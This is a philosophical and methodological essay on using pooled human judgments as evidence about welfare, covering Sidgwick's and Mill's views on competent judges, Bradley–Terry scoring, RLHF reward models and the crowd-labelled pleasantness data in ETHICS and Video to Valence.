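# Pooled human judgments as evidence about welfare, and who counts as a competent judge

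## What it means to pool judgments of welfare

A pooled judgment is a single verdict or score computed from many people's judgments. Several traditions rely on such verdicts to settle questions of welfare, meaning how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Utilitarians, who hold that morality requires the greatest total welfare, have appealed to the common experience of mankind about what makes people happy. Health economists ask members of the public how bad it would be to live with various illnesses. Developers of AI systems pay people to compare a system's answers, then train the system on the results. In all three fields, someone has to decide whose judgments to collect and what the pooled result shows.

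Suppose ten people say which is more pleasant, an hour's walk in the woods or an hour in a warm bath. Seven choose the walk, and someone concludes that the walk is better for people. The ten are raters, people whose judgments are collected to be pooled. The conclusion depends on assumptions about the raters, the question they answered and how their answers are counted.

Raters must have a view to report, but people often answer without one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite Converse's 1964 finding that, on several political issues, people gave essentially random answers when asked the same question a few months apart. Other people form a preference only when asked, so which option they prefer depends on the wording or the order of the options. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which raters failed to notice when the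 experimenters swapped their recorded preferences. Inconsistent answers can change a pooled result substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters were judging contested matters, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that comparing two concrete model outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. Most people probably do have a preference between a walk and a bath, because both are familiar.

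The ten raters are also a sample of the whole population. If half of that population preferred the walk and half the bath, ten people drawn at random would still give the walk seven or more votes about one time in six (176 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of answers).

Raters may also interpret the question differently. If one takes "pleasant" to mean restful and another takes it to mean exhilarating, their different ratings are not a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which different raters take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Asking everyone twice does not expose the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. The question also leaves open whether it is about the rater's own pleasure or that of people in general.

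A seven-to-three vote for the walk over the bath settles which is better for the group only if every vote counts equally and the strength of preferences doesn't matter. Suppose the walk gives each of the seven one unit more pleasure than the bath, but gives each of the three, who have bad knees, four units less. The walk wins the vote but leaves the group five units worse off in total than the bath would. Whoever counts the votes must also decide how to interpret the disagreement, since the three may have misjudged the walk or it may really be less pleasant for them. With more than two options, they must also choose a rule for combining the votes. The Borda count, for example, ranks options by how many times voters place them above another option.

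Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, used a procedure of this kind on a large scale. Crowd workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. One pair compares biting into an apple that looks sweet but turns out to be sour with biting into a laundry detergent capsule because it looks sweet. The workers ranked from the perspective of "a typical person from the US". Seven other workers then ranked each adjacent pair again, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it, which left about 23,000 pairs. The researchers therefore decided for the workers whose pleasure to judge, and discarded much of the disagreement. They chose pleasantness because pleasure and pain influence a person's well-being especially strongly. How good that reason is depends on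 what welfare is.

### What a verdict would have to track

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this "good for" from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. A rater who prefers the walk because it is the more admirable way to spend an hour is therefore not yet judging welfare.

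Most discussions sort theories of welfare into three types, following an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, held that the value of an experience depends on how intense the pleasure is and how long it lasts. If hedonism is true, the more pleasant hour is also the better one for the person, at least if the walk and the bath have no later effects. The raters' verdicts then have to match how the two hours feel to the people who spend them.

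Pleasures are hard to compare because no single sensation seems to be common to everything people enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo. A rater who compares a walk with a bath has to place two quite different feelings on one scale.

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in. If they are right to refuse, then people can accurately judge how pleasant a life is and still misjudge how good it is for the person living it. Hedonists can answer that people refuse because of a common-sense belief that itself promotes pleasure, since people who value their activities for their own sake tend to enjoy them more than people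 who aim at enjoyment.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The machine can't give someone who wants to write a great novel what she wants, because it supplies only the experience of writing one. The view owes much of its standing to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and compare and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. On this theory, a judgment about the walk and the bath has to reflect what the person wants, regardless of how the hour feels.

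Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. If only present desires count, a furious adolescent who wants for a moment to shoot himself would be better off doing it, which hardly anyone believes. If welfare depends on the total of satisfied desires over a life, Parfit's drug example is a problem. The drug is free and harmless and gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking it would add many satisfied desires to a life but seemingly nothing of value. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves this problem, but it would still count the preference of a monk who entered the monastery as a small child and wants to stay because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Each revision makes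 a rater's task more demanding, from noticing what someone wants now to working out what she would want for her whole life if she were fully informed.

According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are often on the list. A verdict would then have to reflect how much of the listed goods each hour contains, and the answer might depend on whether the walker had company. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that something can benefit a person who neither likes nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Another is that a theory can be élitist and true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we know what belongs on the list through reflective judgment, and that hedonists and desire theorists have no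 other basis for their theories either.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Defining pleasure as an experience the subject wants to continue brings hedonism very close to a desire theory, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification than Parfit's. The rough division is enough for the ten raters, because the same seven votes bear on welfare directly if hedonism is true and only indirectly otherwise.

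### Three roles for a verdict

We can ask why a verdict should count, as well as what it is about. Often it counts as evidence. For example, several people might put a hand in the bathwater and say it is too hot for the baby. Their agreement matters because it indicates the water's temperature, which doesn't depend on what they say. A verdict in this evidential role loses its weight once there is reason to think it inaccurate.

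When visitors to a village fair vote for their favourite cake, their votes have a constitutive role, meaning that they make the winning cake the favourite. There is no further fact about which cake is the favourite that all the visitors could have missed.

A customer tells her barber to cut her hair short. The barber has known her for years and is fairly sure she will regret it, but her instruction still counts because it is her hair. A verdict has an authority role when it counts because of who gives it, whether or not it is accurate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) similarly distinguishes between counting people's ratings of AI outputs for their content and counting them because of who gave them.

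The seven-to-three vote for the walk over the bath shows something different in each role. If the vote is evidence, it gives some support to the claim that the walk is more pleasant for most people, and the three dissenters may be wrong. If the verdicts are constitutive, nobody is wrong. The walk is better for seven people and the bath for three, and we need a further principle to say which is better "for people". If the ten have authority, say because they are planning a holiday together and have agreed to vote, they go for a walk, but the vote doesn't settle whether the walk was the more pleasant choice.

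Hedonism and objective list theories treat people's judgments only as evidence about welfare, since neither the pleasure of a walk nor the friendship in it depends on what anyone reports. Desire theories come closer to treating judgments as part of what makes something good for a person, because they hold that a woman's own desire for the walk makes it good for her. But her answer to a survey only reports that desire and may misstate it, and a stranger's answer about her is at most evidence of it.

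When a desire is hypothetical, it is easy to miss the difference between the desire making something good and the desire being a sign that it is good. Suppose a man has no wish to learn the cello but would want to if he knew what it was like. Giving him lessons now satisfies no desire of his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist who says the lessons benefit him anyway has adopted an objective list theory and is using desire to find out what belongs on the list. Who has the authority to decide is a separate question, and a hedonist and a desire theorist can both agree that a salon customer decides about her own hair.

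### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, the ten raters said which of two items was better, but not by how much. Researchers often prefer this to asking for scores out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it partly because a coarse numerical scale would make it hard to distinguish scenarios that are about equally good.

To get from many comparisons to a score for each item, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952. It gives every item a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one item to the other:

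P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If A and B have equal scores, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If the walk has a score of 0.85 and the bath a score of 0, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43 and the probability is 1/1.43, or about 0.70, so the model predicts that about seven raters in ten will choose the walk. In practice, the analyst starts with the raters' answers and looks for the scores that make those answers most probable. For a vote of seven to three, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85.

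The model also predicts how raters would choose between two options that nobody has compared. If raters in turn choose the bath over an hour's gardening by seven to three, the gap between the walk and the gardening is about 1.69, and the model predicts that 84 per cent of raters would choose the walk.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 100.85 and 100 fit the ten answers exactly as well as 0.85 and 0. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an experience is pleasant or merely less painful than another. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably raters choose one item over the other, not how much better that item is. If nine people in ten prefer a bath with slightly nicer soap to the same bath without it, the gap is 2.2, well above the 0.85 between walk and bath, although the soap hardly matters to anyone. The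 formula also has no term for who the rater is, so a gap of 0.85 can stand for ten people who each choose the walk about 70% of the time, or for seven who always choose the walk and three who always choose the bath.

A reward model is trained on raters' comparisons to give any output a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design as a language model with a small added component that produces one number for a question and its answer. Training adjusts the model to score the answers raters chose higher than the ones they rejected, generally using the Bradley–Terry formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons of its answers. They train a reward model on those comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers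 that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one of several methods after a model's initial training, alongside newer ones that reward answers a program can check.

The scores extend to texts that no rater has seen, and the raters' comparisons do not determine those scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, when they used the same formula to train language models to score their scenarios for pleasantness. The best model ordered 81.9 per cent of ordinary test pairs as the raters had, and 67.4 per cent of a harder set. Another model scored a half-full cup above a half-empty one. It also gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101.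 Under the formula, the gap between the first and last of these scores implies that about 98 per cent of people would find the smallest prize more pleasant than the largest.

### Whose verdicts

A competent judge is someone whose verdict on welfare is thought to deserve weight. Candidates include the typical person, whose opinions about happiness represent common sense, and the experienced judge, who has lived through both alternatives and can compare them from memory. Some philosophers look to an idealised judge, a version of an actual person who is fully informed or impartial. Others turn to the person whose life or illness is being judged. In AI training, the judges are either raters whom a developer selects and instructs or a sample meant to represent the public.

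## The common experience of mankind as a standard

Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but Book II of his *Methods of Ethics* (1874) is about someone who wants as much happiness as possible for herself. She could compare feelings directly, such as her memories of an evening with friends and an evening's study, but Sidgwick thought this method uncertain. In the fourth chapter, he asked whether she could instead rely on common sense, by which he meant the current shared opinion about which things make people happy.

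Someone considering a promotion needs other people's judgments for only part of her question. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, reads Sidgwick as defining pleasure as a feeling that appears desirable, simply as a feeling, to the person who has it. Sidgwick called that person's judgment of the feeling "final", but it covers only the feeling she is having. She can't tell from it whether a promotion would bring more such feelings, and people who have been promoted know something about that. In Sidgwick's scheme, common opinion can therefore be evidence about what causes pleasure, but it can't overrule anyone about how a pleasure feels.

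People planning their lives mostly think about the sources of happiness, such as health, money and friends, rather than about happiness itself. One person's estimate of friendship depends on the few friends she has had and on her mood at the time. Someone who has just quarrelled will rate friendship too low, and someone who is lonely may rate it too high. The argument for trusting common opinion is that it combines the experience of many generations, in which these divergences have balanced out, and that nobody can live enough lives to make the same comparison alone. Sidgwick said that he did not wish to undervalue this guidance, but he raised several objections that he called grave.

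### Why the errors may not cancel

At best, the combined estimate is true of an average or typical person. Anyone who differs from that person has to correct the estimate from her own experience, which requires the comparison of feelings she hoped to avoid. For example, a woman who dislikes crowds might learn that most people count company among the chief sources of happiness. To decide how far to discount their opinion, she has to judge how much she enjoys company herself. Common opinion still has some use as a starting point, especially for someone who has not yet tried the thing in question.

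Sidgwick also doubted that most people had the relevant experience. The majority, he wrote, spent most of their time working to keep off starvation and severe discomfort, and filled their little leisure by impulse, routine and habit, without estimating what would please them most. Only the opinion of a comparatively rich and leisured minority would then be usable. His economic premise is out of date in richer countries, but his remark about habit may still hold, since people with more free time do not necessarily think harder about how to spend it. The objection is serious because the case for relying on common opinion drew its strength from the number and variety of lives that opinion was supposed to sum up, and a small class of Victorians with similar incomes and habits offers much less variety.

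Even a large and varied group of people can make the same mistakes. Sidgwick borrowed two phrases from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who called errors peculiar to an individual "idols of the cave" and errors common to human nature "idols of the tribe". Combining opinions protects us only from the individual errors, which tend to cancel out because they point in different directions. Sidgwick thought that one of the common errors is overvaluing absent pleasures that we hope and long for. If everyone who dreams of fame overrates it, combining their opinions won't correct the mistake.

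People also confuse what they want with what they enjoy. Many keep indulging desires that they know from ample experience bring more pain than pleasure when satisfied. Because people tend to call desirable whatever they strongly desire, Sidgwick concluded that common opinion is a compromise between the average force of desires and the average experience of gratifying them. The influence of desire makes common opinion less reliable evidence for a hedonist, though a desire theorist might not mind it.

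Moral and aesthetic preferences distort the estimate in a similar way. Someone may expect to be happiest caring for an elderly parent because she thinks this is the nobler course and assumes, more or less unconsciously, that the nobler course will also be the happier one. Sidgwick thought people lacked adequate grounds for making the same assumption about refined tastes.

It is also unclear whether to look for people's opinions in their actions or their statements. Actions are unreliable evidence because weakness of character often keeps people from doing what they sincerely believe would please them most in the long run. Statements are unreliable because a real preference for refined pleasures is a mark of refined taste, which gives people who lack the preference a motive to claim it, sometimes without noticing. A survey about opera and a count of ticket sales will probably produce different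 results, and Sidgwick gave no rule for choosing between them.

### Wealth, fame and power

After raising these objections to how common opinion forms, Sidgwick examined what people of his own time and country believed. Nearly everyone seemed to agree that the sources of happiness included health, wealth, friendship and family affection, fame and social position, power, interesting work and amusement, knowledge and beauty. They agreed much less about how to rank them. Most would have put health first, though their behaviour did not suggest it.

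They also willingly contradicted the list. The wealthy spent heavily on food and comfort while repeating that hunger is the best sauce. People who risked their health for money agreed that the rich soon get used to luxury and enjoy it no more than the poor enjoy plain food, and that the anxieties of wealth cancel the small advantage that remains. The English pursued rank passionately but told one another that happiness is as easy to find in a cottage as in a palace. They agreed when moralists called fame empty or said that the anxieties and jealousies of power far outweigh its pleasures. Sidgwick thought posthumous fame was the plainest case. People did not think a man imprudent for sacrificing other sources of happiness to it, although he would never know he had it.

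Modern moralists agreed that family life was important, so the evidence for its value seemed stronger. But Sidgwick noted that many men stayed single wherever they could have sex freely without the burden of a family and without serious disapproval. Others condemned these men more as anti-social than as imprudent. The high value that people set on art and learning seemed to come from the real experience of small minorities, who had persuaded the rest that culture was important but had not produced any settled opinion about how important.

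Other minorities rejected the whole list. Many religious people thought all worldly pleasures trifling, as did pessimists and some philosophers who were not pessimists. Sidgwick was reluctant to settle a dispute between philosophers and most other people by majority, since philosophers make a practice of reflecting carefully on what they feel. But philosophers are unusual people, and what they feel may be unusual too. Epicurus and Thomas Hobbes both described pleasure in ways that don't match ordinary experience. Epicurus held that the absence of pain is the highest degree of pleasure, and Hobbes claimed that the satisfactions of curiosity are far more intense than all bodily pleasures.

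Sidgwick called this a dilemma. Most people lack the ability or the habit of observing and recording their experience. The better people are at observing it, the more they usually differ from the ordinary type, so their careful reports describe pleasures unlike most people's. The dilemma depends on skilled observers usually having unusual tastes, a claim Sidgwick supported with the examples of a few famous philosophers. Ordinary people who learned to record their feelings accurately and kept their ordinary tastes would escape it. John Stuart Mill's proposal to consult judges who have experienced both alternatives is another attempt to find well-informed raters.

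Sidgwick still thought common opinion had some value. The things people recommend seldom compete with one another: wealth often brings power and reputation, and the best way to pursue all of them is usually through work that a person enjoys. He explained the contradictions in common opinion as swings between two exaggerations. People overrate wealth while they long for it, then react by underrating it. He estimated that happiness increases much more slowly than wealth, but that wealth does on average bring some increase, at least up to an income above that of the great majority. He reached this estimate by weighing the opposing opinions himself, so his standard was common opinion corrected by his own judgment rather than common opinion itself.

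That left "rather indefinite general rules", which no prudent person should neglect without giving herself a reason. She may know of some peculiarity in her own nature, or she may rely on the experience of people who resemble her more than the average person does, though their experience can also mislead her. A student who has always been happiest alone has a reason to discount what people say about company, but simply feeling like ignoring it is not a reason.

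### Common judgment as support for hedonism

In Book III, Sidgwick consulted common judgment again, this time about what is ultimately good. He argued against the view that knowledge, beauty and virtue are good in themselves, apart from any pleasure they bring. He appealed first to the reader's own intuition on reflection, and then to a comparison of the ordinary judgments of mankind. He argued that people commend these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. They admire a branch of science most when it has proved fruitful. Hardly anyone would still want a particular form of freedom or social order if it were certain to do nothing for the general happiness. When the pursuit of virtue turns into fanaticism and makes people miserable, most would agree that happiness should decide how far to carry it.

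Sidgwick admitted that this argument could not be completely cogent, since several cultivated people disagreed. He also had to explain why ordinary people dislike the doctrine that happiness, understood as a sum of pleasures, is the only ultimate end. He replied that the word "pleasure" makes them think of its coarser kinds, and that the pursuit of happiness sounds selfish. He added that people become happier by caring about other things for their own sake, so it is sensible not to think about pleasure all the time.

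The two appeals to common judgment require different degrees of precision. A person planning her life wants to know how much happiness wealth brings compared with friendship, whereas the argument for hedonism requires only a rough match between what people praise and what produces pleasure. Still, Sidgwick's earlier objections weaken the argument for hedonism. If people assume that noble things must be pleasant, their estimates of pleasure will follow their praise, and that assumption will produce some of the match.

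G. E. Moore replied to Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick had argued that beauty or knowledge has no value apart from the consciousness that accompanies it, and inferred that the value lies in the pleasant consciousness. Moore denied that this follows, because a whole can have value that none of its parts has alone. Enjoying a painting is worth a great deal, even though looking at it without enjoyment and enjoyment without any object may each be worth nothing. To find out what pleasure contributes, we have to consider it in isolation. Moore thought nobody could suppose that consciousness of pleasure alone, with no awareness of anything else, would be very desirable, however much of it there was.

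Moore also accused Sidgwick of misreporting common opinion. People may praise things that lead to pleasure in rough proportion to the pleasure they lead to, though Moore doubted even that. But when people compare states of mind in themselves, apart from their consequences, they judge many less pleasant states to be better than far more pleasant ones. Few would accept a heaven of endless indulgence in the lowest pleasures, without beauty or affection, even if it contained the greatest possible quantity of pleasure.

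Sidgwick could reply that people who judge this way are confusing means with ends, and Moore anticipated that reply. Each man claimed that reflective people shared his view, but neither surveyed anyone. Moore was also discussing what is good, which is broader than welfare. Someone could accept that contemplating beauty makes the world better while denying that it makes the contemplator better off. Even so, if Moore was right about common opinion, rankings of states by pleasantness will differ from rankings by goodness, and a survey that mixes the two questions will measure neither pleasantness nor goodness.

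### Ranking for a typical American

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published a task in which crowd workers ranked scenarios by pleasantness, a modern attempt to collect common opinion about happiness. It is the utilitarian part of ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that also covers justice, duties, virtues and everyday morality. The researchers collected the data in the spring of 2020 from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They used 13,738 pairs of scenarios for training, 4,808 for ordinary testing and 4,272 for a harder test of pairs that two small language models tended to get wrong.

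Workers first had to pass a qualification test. In one sample set, a person was playing a computer game. The best outcome was her cat sleeping on her lap, a worse one was the cat walking on the keyboard, and the worst was the cat spilling coffee on the computer. Another item described a mother looking in on a teenage son with poor grades, and workers had to rank the outcomes for the mother, not the son. The form for writing scenarios told workers not to be controversial and said, "Try not to represent your individual personal opinions". It also told them to make one scenario clearly more pleasant, in a way that other people would agree with.

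The instruction to judge for a typical person from the US builds Sidgwick's first objection into the design. A worker who loathes cats should still put the sleeping cat at the top. Her own experience affects her answer only through her idea of what most Americans like, and Canadian and British workers were estimating what people in another country enjoy. A worker with unusual tastes can therefore still give a useful answer, but two workers can also agree because they share a stereotype.

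The forms did not separate pleasure from other things that people value. Their definition of "pleasant" included solving a problem, finishing a novel or helping a friend, and the qualification test offered "more preferable" as an alternative to "more pleasant". Those activities can all be enjoyable, but a worker who ranks helping a friend highly might be thinking of how it feels, how much people want to do it or how admirable it is. Sidgwick had warned that ordinary estimates mix these considerations.

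To train a model on the rankings, the researchers gave it pairs in which workers had placed scenario s₁ above s₂, and adjusted it to reduce this loss:

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

U is the score that the model gives a scenario, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the gap between two scores. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13 if it is in the right direction and raises it to 2.13 if it is in the wrong one. The loss uses only which side won each surviving comparison, so four votes out of seven have the same effect on training as seven out of seven. The gap between two scores is therefore closer to a measure of how confidently the model predicts which side won than to an estimate of how many people would agree with the ranking.

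RoBERTa-large, one of the models, learned a function with other oddities besides its scores for cash prizes. It rated seeing a starving child in Nigeria (−10.9) as worse than seeing lots of starving people there (−7.8). "Everyone on Earth died" scored higher than a severe car accident. Saving a thousand lives scored 8.8 and saving a million scored 9.3, while being promised $10 by one's mother that day scored 6.3.

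Hendrycks and colleagues regard the ranking of the car accident below the death of everyone as insensitivity to scope, meaning that the scores do not grow with the number of people affected. That criticism seems right for this pair whatever U is supposed to measure, but for the lives saved it depends on what U is supposed to measure. Workers ranked how pleasant each scenario was for the one person in it, and a rescuer's pleasure might well grow very little between saving a thousand lives and saving a million. The small differences between those scores are a fault only if U is supposed to measure everyone's welfare, which the workers' answers could not have supplied.

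### Predicting what other viewers would enjoy

Two years later, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, extended the method to video. They cite Sidgwick to support using pleasantness as a measure of well-being. Their dataset, Video to Valence (valence is how positive or negative a feeling is), contains 26,670 silent clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds. It has 11,038 comparisons for training and 4,947 comparisons and longer rankings for testing. The raters came from a pool of 400 Mechanical Turk workers, mostly in the United States, who had passed a qualification test and were paid 35 cents per task.

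In each task, workers saw 15 pairs of clips and were asked "which video do you think other MTurkers would think is the most pleasant". If they were uncertain, they were to choose the one they found most pleasant themselves. They could state a strong or slight preference for either clip, and could skip one pair per task. The instructions also suggested that workers imagine themselves in the scene beside the person holding the camera. This could change their answers, because a skateboarder's fall may amuse someone watching it on a phone but upset someone standing next to him.

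Here the typical person is, more specifically, another Mechanical Turk worker, and the researchers could check a rater's prediction against other workers' answers, though those answers were also predictions. The researchers monitored how often each worker agreed with the others and dropped those who seemed to be choosing at random, but a careful worker with a poor sense of other people's tastes could look much like a careless one.

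For a companion dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, between 12 and 15 workers per clip chose from 27 emotions those that described how the video made them feel, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. The dataset covers 61,046 clips, and the researchers kept the whole spread of answers for a model to learn. The clips in Video to Valence are a subset of these, so the reported feelings can be used to check the predictions about others. A simple statistical model given all 27 emotions picked the clip that raters had called more pleasant in 89.6 per cent of test comparisons, but in only 51 per cent, barely better than chance, when given joy alone.

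This is good evidence that people can predict which of two clips others will enjoy more, at least when the answer is clear. The researchers had already removed the comparisons on which raters disagreed, which made a match more likely. The same pool of workers also gave both kinds of answer, so the match doesn't show how well they would predict the feelings of people unlike themselves.

### The philosophers' audit and later scores

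For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), philosophers later judged 100 randomly chosen pairs from the ETHICS pleasantness task and disagreed with the crowd workers on 19 per cent. With a sample of that size, the rate for the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 28 per cent. They also objected to the task's name, "Utilitarianism", because hedonism is only one form of that view and utilitarians need not hold that pleasantness is all that matters. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) adds that a single number for each scenario may miss long-term effects and the variety of people's emotional responses.

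The complaint about the name is correct, but the disagreement over labels is harder to interpret. The philosophers described their own labels as more expert than the crowd's because of their professional training. Training in ethics helps someone tell hedonism from utilitarianism, but it doesn't obviously help them know what a typical American enjoys. On Sidgwick's account, it might even count against them as a judge. Still, the workers were asked for pairs in which one scenario was clearly more pleasant. If careful readers reject about one label in five, many pairs are either mislabelled or less clear than the researchers intended.

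The audit also affects how we should read the models' scores. Someone who judged exactly like the philosophers would match the crowd's labels about 81 per cent of the time. The best model of 2020 scored about the same, 81.9 per cent, on the ordinary test. Whether it had learned what is pleasant depends on whether the crowd or the philosophers were right about the disputed pairs.

Those early scores are now out of date. GPT-3, which had no special training on the task and rated each scenario from 1 to 10, ordered 73.7 per cent of the ordinary pairs correctly and 64.8 per cent of the harder ones. On Video to Valence, the best video model of 2022 ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs correctly, but it put only 44.6 per cent of the lists of three or four clips entirely in the right order, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

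For *JETHICS*, a more recent Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) had crowd workers write pairs of similar situations and label the one that gives greater well-being. After seeing eight solved examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, agreed with the labels on 93.4 per cent of a sample of 1,000. GPT-4o mini agreed on 59.7 per cent. These figures don't exactly measure progress on the American task, because the pairs and the language differ. But a general model can evidently predict this kind of majority verdict very well without special training.

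Other high figures for ETHICS need careful interpretation. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports accuracies of 89 to 96 per cent for GPT-4.1, depending on the wording of the prompt. It scored answers about whether something is unacceptable, which apparently come from a different part of the dataset.

Researchers still use the pleasantness pairs for other purposes. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used the training pairs to look for the internal components of language models involved in utilitarian reasoning, by asking the models which of two situations is "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective". If the philosophers' complaint is right, such a search may find components that respond to pleasantness, which a model could use without any utilitarian reasoning.

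### What goes out with the disagreement

Both American teams discarded comparisons on which raters disagreed, but they set very different thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a ranking if only a majority of seven workers confirmed it. If the population were evenly split over a pair, and the seven were a random sample of it, the writer's ranking would still be confirmed half the time. Some of the philosophers' 19 disagreements may therefore concern pairs on which people had no common judgment. Hendrycks's team was stricter in the other parts of ETHICS that used a vote, where it required agreement from either at least four of five workers or all of three.

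For Video to Valence, Mazeika and colleagues kept a comparison only if at least eight of nine workers agreed. A pair on which people were evenly split would pass that test about 4 per cent of the time. A pair on which four in five people prefer the same clip, which most people would call common opinion, would pass only about 44 per cent of the time. The comparisons that remain therefore show something closer to unanimity, while those in the ETHICS task may include near ties.

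The Japanese data illustrate how much raters can disagree before researchers remove the disputed examples. Three or four workers checked each label, and Takeshita and Rzepka measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.18 for well-being and at least 0.59 for every other topic in the dataset. If the two answers were equally common, 0.18 would mean that a pair of raters agreed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The workers used their own conceptions of well-being, which Takeshita and Rzepka think explains the low figure. They argue that the dataset's quality did not suffer, because they excluded examples with split votes.

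That defence works if the purpose is to test whether a model knows the answers that nearly everyone would give. Hendrycks and colleagues had this purpose, and said that ETHICS is meant to test everyday ethical understanding, not judgment about dilemmas or cases where people disagree significantly. A model that prefers swallowing detergent to biting a sour apple has made a mistake, whatever the right theory of welfare is. Used this way, the dataset resembles Sidgwick's indefinite general rules, which are reliable where hardly anyone would dispute them.

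The claim that the data represent common judgment about welfare is much stronger, and the filtering undermines it. The researchers produced the high agreement on the surviving pairs by removing the others, so it cannot show how far people agree about happiness in general. The ETHICS data also cannot show how much disagreement there was, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw answers. Nor does the filter remove errors that everyone shares. If everyone overestimates how pleasant it is to be rich, pairs that reflect the mistake pass unanimously, while a pair that divides people who have been rich from people who have not is likely to fail.

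A model trained on the remaining examples still scores every input because it has no way to abstain. It gave a number even to the meaningless string "jdkfjlsd". If asked to compare a quiet life with a famous one, a question on which Sidgwick found people contradicting themselves, it would return two scores with no sign that the question is contested.

Mazeika and colleagues kept viewers' disagreements in the Video Cognitive Empathy dataset, partly because filtering strictly for agreement would have left a small dataset. For one clip, 79 per cent of viewers reported amusement and 7 per cent reported pain on behalf of the person in it. A majority vote on whether the clip was pleasant would have recorded only the amusement.

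## Judges who have experienced both alternatives

Common opinion includes the views of people who have never tried the things they are ranking. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought that only people who had experienced two pleasures could say which was better. He was replying to critics who said that a philosophy with no higher end than pleasure was fit only for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had mostly defended mental pleasures on the practical grounds that they last longer, cost less and carry fewer risks than bodily ones. Mill accepted those arguments but also claimed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so that a small amount of one kind can be worth more than a large amount of another.

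Mill required a judge to have experienced both pleasures and to be equally capable of enjoying them. Gibbs (1986) points out in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill also required habits of "self-consciousness and self-observation". Crisp (1997) adds in *Welfare and Pleasure*, a chapter of his book on Mill, that judges must have enjoyed each pleasure properly. A man who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer can't tell us much about the pleasure of philosophy.

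Mill held that if all or almost all judges who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it, that one is the more desirable. If they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature is capable of enjoying, he thought its quality outweighs quantity so far that quantity hardly matters. If the judges disagree, the majority's judgment "must be admitted as final". He did not explain how a narrow majority fits with his earlier requirement of near agreement.

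Mill was sure that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if persuaded that the fool was more satisfied with his life. Someone with few capacities can satisfy them easily, but Mill called this contentment rather than happiness. He therefore thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If the fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Plato made much the same argument in the *Republic*, where only the wise have experienced every kind of pleasure.

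### Why there is no higher court

Anyone who wants to overrule judges who have experienced both pleasures needs better evidence than theirs. People who have experienced only one know less, so the evidence would have to come from a measurement that does not depend on anyone's experience. Mill could see no such measurement. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we ask people who have had both. We also have to ask people who have felt both a pleasure and a pain whether the pleasure is worth the pain, since the two have no common unit. Even a brain scan would not obviously help, because researchers could learn which scans indicate more pleasure only by asking people what they felt.

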